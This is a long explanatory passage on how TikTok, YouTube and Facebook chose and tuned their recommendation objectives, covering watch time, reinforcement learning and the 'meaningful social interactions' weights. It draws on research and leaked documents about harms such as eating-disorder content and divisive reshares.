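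### Eating disorders and self-harm

The clearest comparison between vulnerable people and others is in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (2024). Griffiths, Harris and colleagues obtained a month of TikTok records, covering 1.03 million videos, from 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 people without. The feeds of those with eating disorders had 146% more videos about appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more about dieting, according to the results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. They also had 4,343% more "toxic" videos, which promote anorexia, or about 44 times as many, a ratio so large that it usually means the comparison group saw hardly any.

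People with eating disorders were much more likely to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them, such as by liking them, according to a review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*. The reviewers suspect that watch time explains the gap, in which case a person who can't look away from a video is shown more like it.

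Trying to recover from an eating disorder may not stop TikTok from recommending videos that promote one. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders. Those who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders, with a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much each person used TikTok. This is probably because the same people watch both kinds of video, so a system that learns from viewing treats the two kinds as similar. Recovery hashtags are also unreliable labels. Of 250 popular posts that used them, half contained elements that encourage disordered eating, such as weight comparisons.

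Meta, which owns Instagram, found a similar pattern in a larger group. In the 2023–24 school year, it surveyed 1,149 teenagers and checked by hand what they had seen on the app over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. Violent, risky and other sensitive material was also about twice as common in their feeds. Meta's researchers said they couldn't tell whether the bad feelings or the posts came first, since unhappy teenagers may look for such posts.

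That uncertainty applies to every study of real users here. Test accounts help reduce it by showing that watching alone can increase a topic's share of the feed. So these patterns probably arise both because vulnerable people pay more attention to this material and because the system responds by showing them more of it.

The evidence on self-harm is weaker. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of about 5,280 people, 83% said they had seen self-harm content they hadn't searched for. But nearly all respondents had a history of self-harm, so there was no real comparison group. A national survey in Australia, *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, allowed a comparison. About half of respondents had come across content about self-harm or suicide, and the rate was higher among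 young people, including those with experience of self-harm or suicide. Neither result separates what an algorithm recommended from what a friend posted.

Personalised feeds can also help people with these conditions. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with 31 British adults with eating disorders, who reported both harm and help. Amy Russell, one of the TikTok users in the *Washington Post* story, first suspected she had ADHD because of videos in her feed. A doctor confirmed it two years later and treatment improved her life, but she then couldn't get rid of the videos.

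### Does the algorithm know people better than they know themselves?

Many TikTok users have said that the algorithm knows them better than they know themselves, and Russell's story seems to support them. The system does have an advantage, since nobody remembers how many seconds they spent on each of last month's videos or can compare themselves with millions of strangers. But it is much better at sorting people into groups than at judging one person.

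The 88% figure from the Facebook study illustrates the difference. Suppose a model is right about 88% of gay men and 88% of straight men, which is more than the pairing test implies. Among 1,000 men, of whom 50 are gay, it would correctly pick out 44 gay men but also wrongly pick out 114 straight men. Only 28% of the men it picked would be gay, so its guess about any one of them would usually be wrong. That is still very useful for a feed, because a video for gay men would reach its audience more than five times as often as it would at random.

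Predictions of single choices are weaker still, as the low engagement rates on recommended posts suggest. But a feed can seem uncanny because people remember the one video that described them exactly and forget the dozens that didn't. Some of the videos they remember would have described almost anyone. Eric Whittington, who makes popular videos about ADHD, told the *Post* that each of his videos probably applies to a broad section of the public. The psychiatrist Anthony Yeung studied 100 top TikTok videos about ADHD and found that about half were misleading.

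Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that algorithms trained on behaviour mostly learn fast, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and consistent than considered judgments and therefore easier to predict. The paper presents an argument rather than a new experiment, but it fits the cases above, since a pause over a sad video and a click on a toenail are both quick reactions.

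People know things about themselves that a viewing record doesn't contain. The people with eating disorders in the 2024 study spent about as much time on TikTok as the comparison group, but found it substantially harder to stop, as Griffiths and colleagues note in their review. A system that measured only minutes would not have detected this difference. Russell knows she wants up to 30% of her TikTok feed to be cute cat videos, but she told the *Post* that they "disappear really quickly".

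## What happened when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time?

A viewing record shows what people watched, but not whether they were glad they watched it. Since 2011, YouTube's engineers have changed the objective of their recommender system several times because of this gap. Each change addressed a real fault but introduced a new one. The engineers have described much of this publicly, so the history is unusually well documented, though mostly by the company itself.

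### From popularity to clicks

When YouTube started building its recommender system in 2008, the site ranked videos by popularity. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos would see the latest sports and music, because those had the most views. According to YouTube's history of the system, few people chose videos from this ranking, and most viewing began with a search or a link from another site.

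Personalised recommendations fixed this by comparing each person with others who watched similar things. By 2011 the engineers had set the system to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But people click before they have seen the video, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations that year, described the result in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the punch. They would then try another video, and perhaps another, and the system counted each of these clicks as a success.

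### The switch to watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Goodrow and Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, recall in *Stretch* that the argument that followed took six months. (*Stretch* is a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*.) Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie one by the end. Google's search engineers wanted to show the first video, and Goodrow wanted to show the second. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching even two minutes of the long video than all of the short one.

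Watch time is evidence of how much people value a video, and often good evidence, but people can also spend time on things they don't value. Goodrow treated watch time and value as the same thing.

YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012. The week before, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* had compared counting clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. The system would still use clicks, but time watched would matter most. Views fell by about 20% in one day, but just as many people kept visiting the site, and total watch time rose. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, according to an *AdWeek* figure that Business Insider quoted. Only two of those twelve months came after the switch, so the switch may not explain the whole increase.

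Some people who made misleading videos lost their livelihoods. One called Goodrow and said he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

Meyerson told video makers in *YouTube Now* that YouTube also favoured videos that led to longer viewing sessions, including whatever people watched next. Making a video shorter so that more people finished it wouldn't help, and padding it out could backfire if viewers got bored.

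### A better signal or a better business?

Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the switch in the research literature and in YouTube's own statements. One is that watch time is a better measure than clicks of whether people like a video. The other is that longer sessions mean more advertising. Both can be true, and Meyerson gave both in the same paragraph.

Goodrow expected the switch to reduce revenue at first, because YouTube showed ads only before a video started and people would start fewer videos. This is weak evidence against the idea that YouTube made the switch for money. But Goodrow also expected longer viewing to attract more advertising, which would attract more video makers and then more viewers. Either concern for viewers or a desire for revenue could have been reason enough to switch, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

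### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. This was about ten times the daily viewing in 2012, and a little under 20% of the time the world spent watching television. The Information reported that the company told employees the target was more important than other measures, including revenue.

From then on, Goodrow's team measured how every change affected watch time. In 2016 alone it found about 150 improvements, some worth as little as 0.2%. Even if each had added only 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%. Goodrow had promised to resign if YouTube missed the deadline. Wojcicki called the target "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and feared that it could do harm if the company didn't manage it properly.

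YouTube reached its target of a billion hours of watch time a day in the autumn of 2016. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow presented this as a measure of how much people enjoyed the videos. In February 2026, a senior executive defended the target in a California court as a measure of value to users and not of addiction (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*).

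### Predicting seconds instead of clicks

YouTube had to predict watch time in order to raise it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the neural network that YouTube was using by then. It had the usual two stages, and the ranking stage estimated how long the person would watch each candidate video.

It did this by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events such as clicks. Logistic regression learns the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If people click on a video 10 times in 100 showings, the odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. Normally every showing counts equally. YouTube's engineers instead gave each showing without a click a weight of 1, and each showing with a click a weight equal to the number of seconds watched. The odds then become

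learned odds = total seconds watched ÷ number of showings without a click.

Here are two invented videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 10 | 30 |
| Seconds watched per click | 60 | 5 |
| Learned odds | 600/90 ≈ 6.7 | 150/70 ≈ 2.1 |
| Actual seconds watched per showing | 6.0 | 1.5 |

Video B could be the man talking about the punch. It gets three times as many clicks as A, so it would come first in a system that ranks by clicks, but the new formula puts A first.

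The learned odds are higher than the actual watch time per showing, because the formula divides by the showings without a click instead of by all showings. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows that they are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − click rate), which is 11% too high for A and 43% for B. The error hardly matters when clicks are rare. In a simulation with one click per thousand showings, the estimate was within about 0.1% of the true average, but it was twice the true average when people clicked half the time.

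The error can also put videos in the wrong order. Suppose a third video gets 60 clicks in 100 showings, and each click leads to 9 seconds of watching. Its learned odds are 540/40 = 13.5, about double A's, although people watch it for only 5.4 seconds per showing. The method therefore suits a page where people skip most of the thumbnails. Engineers have adapted it for apps like TikTok by replacing the click with something rarer, such as watching for longer than a set time.

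### Rewarding what happens next

The formula above values one video at a time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a YouTube system that also took later viewing into account. It used reinforcement learning, which means training a system by trial and reward, often to maximise reward over many steps. REINFORCE is an older, general-purpose algorithm for doing this. At YouTube it worked roughly as follows:

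1. The system summarises a person's history as a list of numbers and uses it to give each of millions of videos a probability of recommending it.
2. It records a reward for each recommendation. If the person doesn't click, the reward is zero. If they do, it depends on what they do, such as how long they watch, and also includes what they do over the next 4 to 10 hours.
3. It raises the probability of recommending videos that came before large rewards.

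YouTube had no realistic simulation of its users, so its system couldn't practise millions of times the way a chess system can by playing against itself. Random recommendations would have annoyed real users, so the system learned mostly from logs of what older recommender systems had shown. Those logs contain more data about the videos that the older systems recommended most. Suppose an older system recommended video X 50 times and video Y once, and people liked both equally. The log would then contain 50 times as much reward for X, and a new system that learned from it directly would favour X only because the old one had shown it more often.

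To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiplied each example by

weight = new system's probability ÷ old system's probability.

If the new system currently gives X and Y a probability of 10% each, each example of X gets a weight of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and the example of Y gets 0.10/0.01 = 10. The 50 examples of X now count for 10 in total, the same as the single example of Y.

The researchers tested the correction in a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old system that showed the worst items most often. By their formula, an uncorrected system would end up choosing the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst one. With the correction, the system learned to choose the best item every time.

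The correction was harder to apply at YouTube. Several older systems had produced the logs without recording the probability of showing each video, so Chen and colleagues trained another part of the network to estimate it. Videos that the old systems rarely showed could also get enormous weights, which let a few lucky results distort the training. To limit this, the researchers capped the weight at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150 in a live test, watch time dropped by 0.52%. To simplify the calculation, they corrected only for the current recommendation, not the ones that followed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) extends the correction to several steps.

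YouTube recommends a whole page of videos at once, but the corrected system focused too heavily on finding the single best one. Chen and colleagues added a multiplier, K(1 − p)^(K − 1), where p is the video's current probability and K is the number of recommendations, which they set to 16. The multiplier is close to 16 for a very unlikely video and falls to about 0.6 when the probability reaches 20%. So the system stops promoting a video that will probably appear on the page anyway, which leaves room for the second best.

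In live tests, correcting for the old systems' choices almost tripled the share of suggestions from outside the videos those systems had favoured most. It made no clear difference to watch time, but people viewed 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that viewers were enjoying themselves more, although YouTube had stopped maximising views in 2012 because they were a poor sign of enjoyment. The change for whole pages raised watch time by 0.85%, while views fell slightly.

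Chen and colleagues describe the goal as users' long-term satisfaction, but the system stops counting after 4 to 10 hours. If someone watches until three in the morning and regrets it the next day, the reward includes the watching but not the regret. (Whether such a system could also earn more by changing what its users like is a separate question.)

### Asking viewers

YouTube had already begun to look for a better measure than watch time. In its history of the system, it mentions people who stay up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. Wojcicki and Goodrow date the first use of viewer satisfaction in recommendations to 2015, while a spokeswoman quoted in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) dated it to 2016.

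YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos the viewer rates four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If 1,000 people each watch a ten-minute video and 300 of them would give it at least four stars, the video has 3,000 minutes of valued watchtime out of 10,000 minutes watched. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. It tests the model on survey answers that were kept out of the training data, but this can't show how well the model predicts the ratings of people who never answer surveys.

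A more serious problem is that people rate videos they have chosen to watch. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be unfairly low. In December 2018, many viewers clicked dislike on YouTube's own review of the year to protest how the company treated video makers.

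By 2019 YouTube had another internal measure, "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than hold people's attention. According to Bergen and Shaw's sources, the measure already influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers, although the company hadn't settled how it worked.

### Overruling the viewers

YouTube sometimes overrules clicks, watch time and surveys because, in its own example, someone may be very satisfied with a video that claims the Earth is flat. It began doing so in 2011, when it stopped recommending videos that its software classed as racy or violent.

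In 2015 YouTube began to demote tabloid-style videos, such as "World's Worst Parents", which had a picture of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent. YouTube kept the limits anyway, and within about three months watch time was half a percent higher than it would have been without the change. If the company had relied on a three-week test, it would have concluded that demoting these videos reduced watch time.

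The largest change of this kind came in 2019, when YouTube started to demote "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or that spread misinformation. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos using public guidelines, and software trained on their ratings then rates videos across the whole site. In the United States, people spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

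The drop is large, but it excludes borderline videos that people reach through subscriptions, searches or links, which now account for most of the views. The figure also comes from YouTube itself. If the company used the same software to demote the videos and to measure the drop, any videos the software missed would be neither demoted nor counted.

YouTube adds that borderline videos are no more engaging on average than others, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than round-Earth ones. But a personalised system can find the few people who will watch flat-Earth videos for hours and recommend the videos only to them, so these figures don't show whether the old objective favoured such videos for some viewers.

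Demotion also required YouTube to decide which videos are misleading, a judgment it could avoid while it only counted minutes watched. The company admits that people often disagree about what counts as misinformation, and gives this as a reason to demote such videos rather than delete them.

### Agents that write reward functions

YouTube's help pages now give the system two goals, which are to help people find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Neither is a number, so someone still has to turn them into a reward function, the formula that scores each outcome during training. In 2026 language models began to do some of this work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe agents based on Google's Gemini models that propose changes to YouTube's recommender system and test them on real users. For reward functions,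 the process has four steps:

1. An agent searches the logs for patterns, for example that people watch shared videos for longer.
2. It writes a new reward function in code and trains a recommender model with it.
3. It scores the model on a separate measure, such as how well its predictions match which videos people watched for a long time. It can't just compare prediction errors, because a model that only has to predict clicks has an easier task than one that also has to predict satisfaction.
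4. Once a day, a second agent picks the most promising candidates and runs A/B tests on them. It writes the results in a journal that both agents read before they make their next proposals.

Human engineers supply the initial research idea and review the test results at the end. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for a human workflow. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

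One agent changed the reward function to account for whether the person is actively engaging with content on the site. This raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for one part of the site by 0.17%. In another case, the agents adjusted four settings of an existing reward function in two weeks, after engineers had tried for several months without finding values that improved both metrics. On average, the agents' improvements did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64% of the changes launched by hand over six months.

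These gains are small, but YouTube is so large that if the YouTube-wide metric were watch time, a 0.05% gain on a billion hours a day would add 500,000 hours a day. Wang and colleagues don't name the metrics, so outsiders can't tell whether people valued the site more or only used it more. They discuss the gap between what a model learns to predict and what satisfies people, but they instruct the agent that writes reward functions to look for signals that predict engagement.

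Running this many experiments also produces more false successes. Of 100 changes that had no effect, two or three would look beneficial by chance at the usual 95% confidence level. The published gains from new reward functions are probably real, since most are well outside their margins of error, but picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate the size of the gains.

Others besides YouTube are automating this work. *RecHarness* (2026) lists four other systems in which language models propose and test improvements to recommender systems. Wang and colleagues expect human engineers to focus on guardrails, ethical constraints and long-term plans instead. The example guardrail in their published prompt is an instruction not to let an unnamed metric rise by more than 1%.

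## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions"?

In 2018 Facebook decided it was giving too much weight to time spent, and began to rank its News Feed by how much people interacted with one another. It called the new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Within a year, the company's researchers were warning that the change favoured angry and misleading posts. Outsiders know this mainly because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large set of internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

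### EdgeRank

Around 2010 Facebook ordered the feed with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers wrote by hand. As Narayanan describes it in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, it worked roughly like this:

priority = affinity × weight for the type of post ÷ age of the post.

Affinity was an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the poster, based on things like whether they had interacted recently. The type weight was the engineers' guess at what people find engaging, so photos got more than text. Suppose that your sister posted a photo six hours ago (affinity 0.9, type weight 2) and a former colleague wrote an update one hour ago (affinity 0.2, type weight 1). The photo scores 0.9 × 2 ÷ 6 = 0.30 and the update scores 0.20, so the photo comes first although it is older. (The numbers are invented.)

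Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. Models predicted what each user would do with each post, so engineers no longer had to decide that photos should rank above text, and one person's feed could favour photos while another's favoured events. But someone still had to decide how much weight to give a like, a comment or a reshare.

### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the new ranking on 11 January 2018. The feed would put posts from friends and family first and show less from publishers and brands (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). Adam Mosseri, who then ran News Feed, said the aim was more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation" (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, 2018). Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching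 video was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Three weeks later the company reported that changes to the feed had cut time spent by roughly 5% (Fortune, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, 2018), but it was too soon to judge the new ranking.

Facebook also had a less publicised reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from the leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and paragraph about the death of someone's dog, had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually leave Facebook. They never fully worked out the cause, but suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out ordinary people's posts.

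In a May 2018 presentation, one Facebook employee argued that ranking itself discouraged personal sharing, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. A ranked feed hides posts from people who don't interest a user, so users can add them as friends without having to scroll past their posts. But the more loose acquaintances users add, the employee said, the less they want to share anything personal. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

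Facebook had both ethical and business reasons to make the change. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn its users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### Choosing the weights in a little over a month

Facebook settled on the goal in November 2017 and wanted the weights ready by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that staff asked in an internal note how to set the weights rigorously "in a little over one month". They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also examined experiments that gave people slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many extra posts each kind of feedback would lead people to write.

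The survey and the experiments measured different things. A comment that prompts someone to post again is useful to Facebook whether or not the person found it meaningful. The survey also found that many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Yet reshares with a few words added ended up in the top category. The weights for the first half of 2018 were:

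| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This reflected the survey's main finding, that people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

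A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. Before launch, the company tested the new scale at three strengths on some users.

### How a post got its score

To rank a feed, the system had to apply the weights to interactions that hadn't happened yet. In Narayanan's reconstruction, a model predicted how likely the user was to interact with each post in each way, and the system calculated

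score = affinity × sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all types of interaction.

The hypothetical example below leaves out affinity and counts only likes (1 point), reactions (5) and reshares with added text (30). Post A could be a friend's holiday photo, and post B could be an alarming news story.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a reaction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
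| Probability of a reshare | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Score with reshares at 30 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.18 | 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.43 |
| Score with reshares at 1.5 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.0015 = 0.1515 | 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.145 |

B ranks first, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like A. The user has only a 1% chance of resharing B, but that chance accounts for 0.30 of B's 0.43 points. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. At that weight, A ranks slightly ahead with the same posts and the same user tastes.

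Affinity was supposed to help friends' posts, such as the holiday photo, rank higher. Narayanan points out that a system built purely for engagement wouldn't need it, since the model would learn which users respond more to friends. Engineers apparently added it to favour friends and family even when that reduced engagement. If B came from a stranger, the 0.3 multiplier would reduce its score to 0.13, below A's. However, public posts also reach people through friends who reshare them, and affinity does much less to lower the ranking of those posts.

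Another part of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. So a post could rank highly in someone's feed partly because of how other people were expected to respond.

### What the company's researchers found

The change helped the business. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but Metz, citing an internal note from November 2019, reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

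The benefits varied by country and didn't last. By April 2018 Facebook was losing daily Android users in India because of MSI, and by the end of September it was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Data scientists had also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had got worse.

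In November 2018 a researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw a similar problem at 13 other popular publishers and sites. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a story about a scandal may attract both. Either way, a publisher who noticed the pattern would have a reason to run more such stories. Other researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A system that gives up to 30 points for a reshare will tend to promote whatever people reshare most, including this material.

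### Publishers and parties adapt

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the autumn of 2018. One of BuzzFeed's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Its posts about animals and self-care reached few people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

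Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same, according to an internal report from April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. But parties rarely volunteer that they have become more negative, and parties in several countries gave the same explanation.

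Data from outside the company is harder to interpret. In early 2019 people liked, shared and commented on stories about 50% more than in 2018, according to NewsWhip tracking data cited in Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019). Stories about abortion, religion and guns did well, and "angry" was the top reaction to political content. But Nieman Lab noted that these stories might have risen without the algorithm's help. The most shared story of 2019 at that point was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. Its headline placed him "in our area", so many people who shared it probably thought he was near them.

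### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016, and from 2017 it counted each as five likes. An employee asked at the time whether this would favour controversial posts. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 data scientists found angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although this would lead the system to show them more of those things.

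Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article's headline was misleading, because "love" was also worth five points. That is correct, and Facebook didn't single out anger. Anger was also the rarest reaction. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three buttons. The weight therefore can't have made the whole feed angry, but it could still have greatly boosted the posts that provoked the most anger.

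Facebook cut all reactions to four points in 2018. In 2019 staff proposed weighting emotions differently, but managers rejected the idea at the last minute. In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, the company cut all reactions to 1.5 points. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were just as active as before.

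Some other faults had little to do with emotion. Until late 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes. Live videos could get up to 600 times the normal weight, because Facebook wanted people to try the feature. Facebook also set no upper limit on a post's final ranking score. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. When Facebook tried to demote such a post by halving its score, the post still had 500 million points and stayed at the top.

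### Slowing the reshares

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The following spring, Facebook removed downstream MSI from the ranking of political and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. The integrity team, which works on the quality of content, wanted to extend the change to all other posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, wrote after a meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension but wouldn't launch it if it caused a "material tradeoff" with MSI.

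The company did go further in some countries at risk of violence. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan, staff proposed to compare three changes over a month:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that were two or more reshares away from the original
- removing downstream MSI for all posts

None of these required anyone to judge whether a post was true. The staff considered this an advantage because Facebook's software failed to recognise many political posts in these countries. An employee added that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

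Narayanan suspects that cutting the reshare weight in 2020 also backfired. Comments kept their high weight, so they then counted far more than anything else, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. This is plausible, but no published document confirms it.

In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* that news then lost far more attention than it had after the 2018 change. Reactions to posts from 40 US news organisations fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organisations didn't post less. Reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of sports leagues and restaurant chains, rose by 78%. After Meta stopped demoting political content in January 2025, reactions to news recovered,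 especially for low-quality outlets. Reactions are only an indirect measure of how many people saw a post, but a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to explain the fall, because reactions to the other pages rose.

### "Bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook surveyed users on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*). Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to demote posts that users would probably rate bad.

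The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each one less strongly. The company approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed and had no effect on the number of visits. In their summary, the staff wrote that the first results had been good except for the fall in visits, which "motivated us to try a different approach".

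A spokesman replied that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but according to the summary, the company tried something else because visits fell. Facebook had been able to fix the problem with the angry reaction without losing visits. This time it had to give up some visits or accept some bad posts, and it chose to keep the visits.

### What the leaked documents can prove

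Many of the documents are posts and comments from Facebook's internal social network. A former employee warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that people often wrote these off the cuff, about decisions they weren't involved in. The published versions hide names and job titles, so a reader can't easily tell an expert's analysis from a passing remark. Some also describe only a single case, such as the employee's account of their mother becoming polarised.

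The company's A/B tests are better evidence because they can show cause and effect. For example, the tests of downstream MSI support the claim that this part of the score spread false content.

But an experiment that compares users on two rankings can't measure how publishers and parties adapt. If Facebook had kept 1% of users on the old ranking, a Polish party that turned negative to suit the other 99% would have sent the same negative posts to everyone, so the comparison would have missed much of the effect. Facebook replied that it had tested several versions before launch, but those tests had the same limitation. They could show how users responded to the new ranking, but publishers had not yet had time to respond to it.

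Facebook also replied that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before the platform existed. In a statement to Fox Business for *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. The point about history is fair, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the change had unhealthy side effects on politics and news. More divisive posts also don't necessarily change anyone's views. One of the 2020 election experiments listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* found that reshares spread political news without detectably affecting opinions.

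### How Meta ranks posts now

Facebook still ranks posts from friends, groups and pages by combining predictions. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system ranks about 500 posts after a quick first selection. A separate system chooses suggestions from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Meta has published a list of its predictions for the feed, which come from more than 100 models. Two of those it uses most are the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post and the number of extra comments the post will get if the user shares it, which resembles downstream MSI. The system also predicts whether people would say in a survey that a post was worth their time, and it now ranks posts lower if they are likely to make the user click "angry". Meta doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for posts A and B with today's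 formula.

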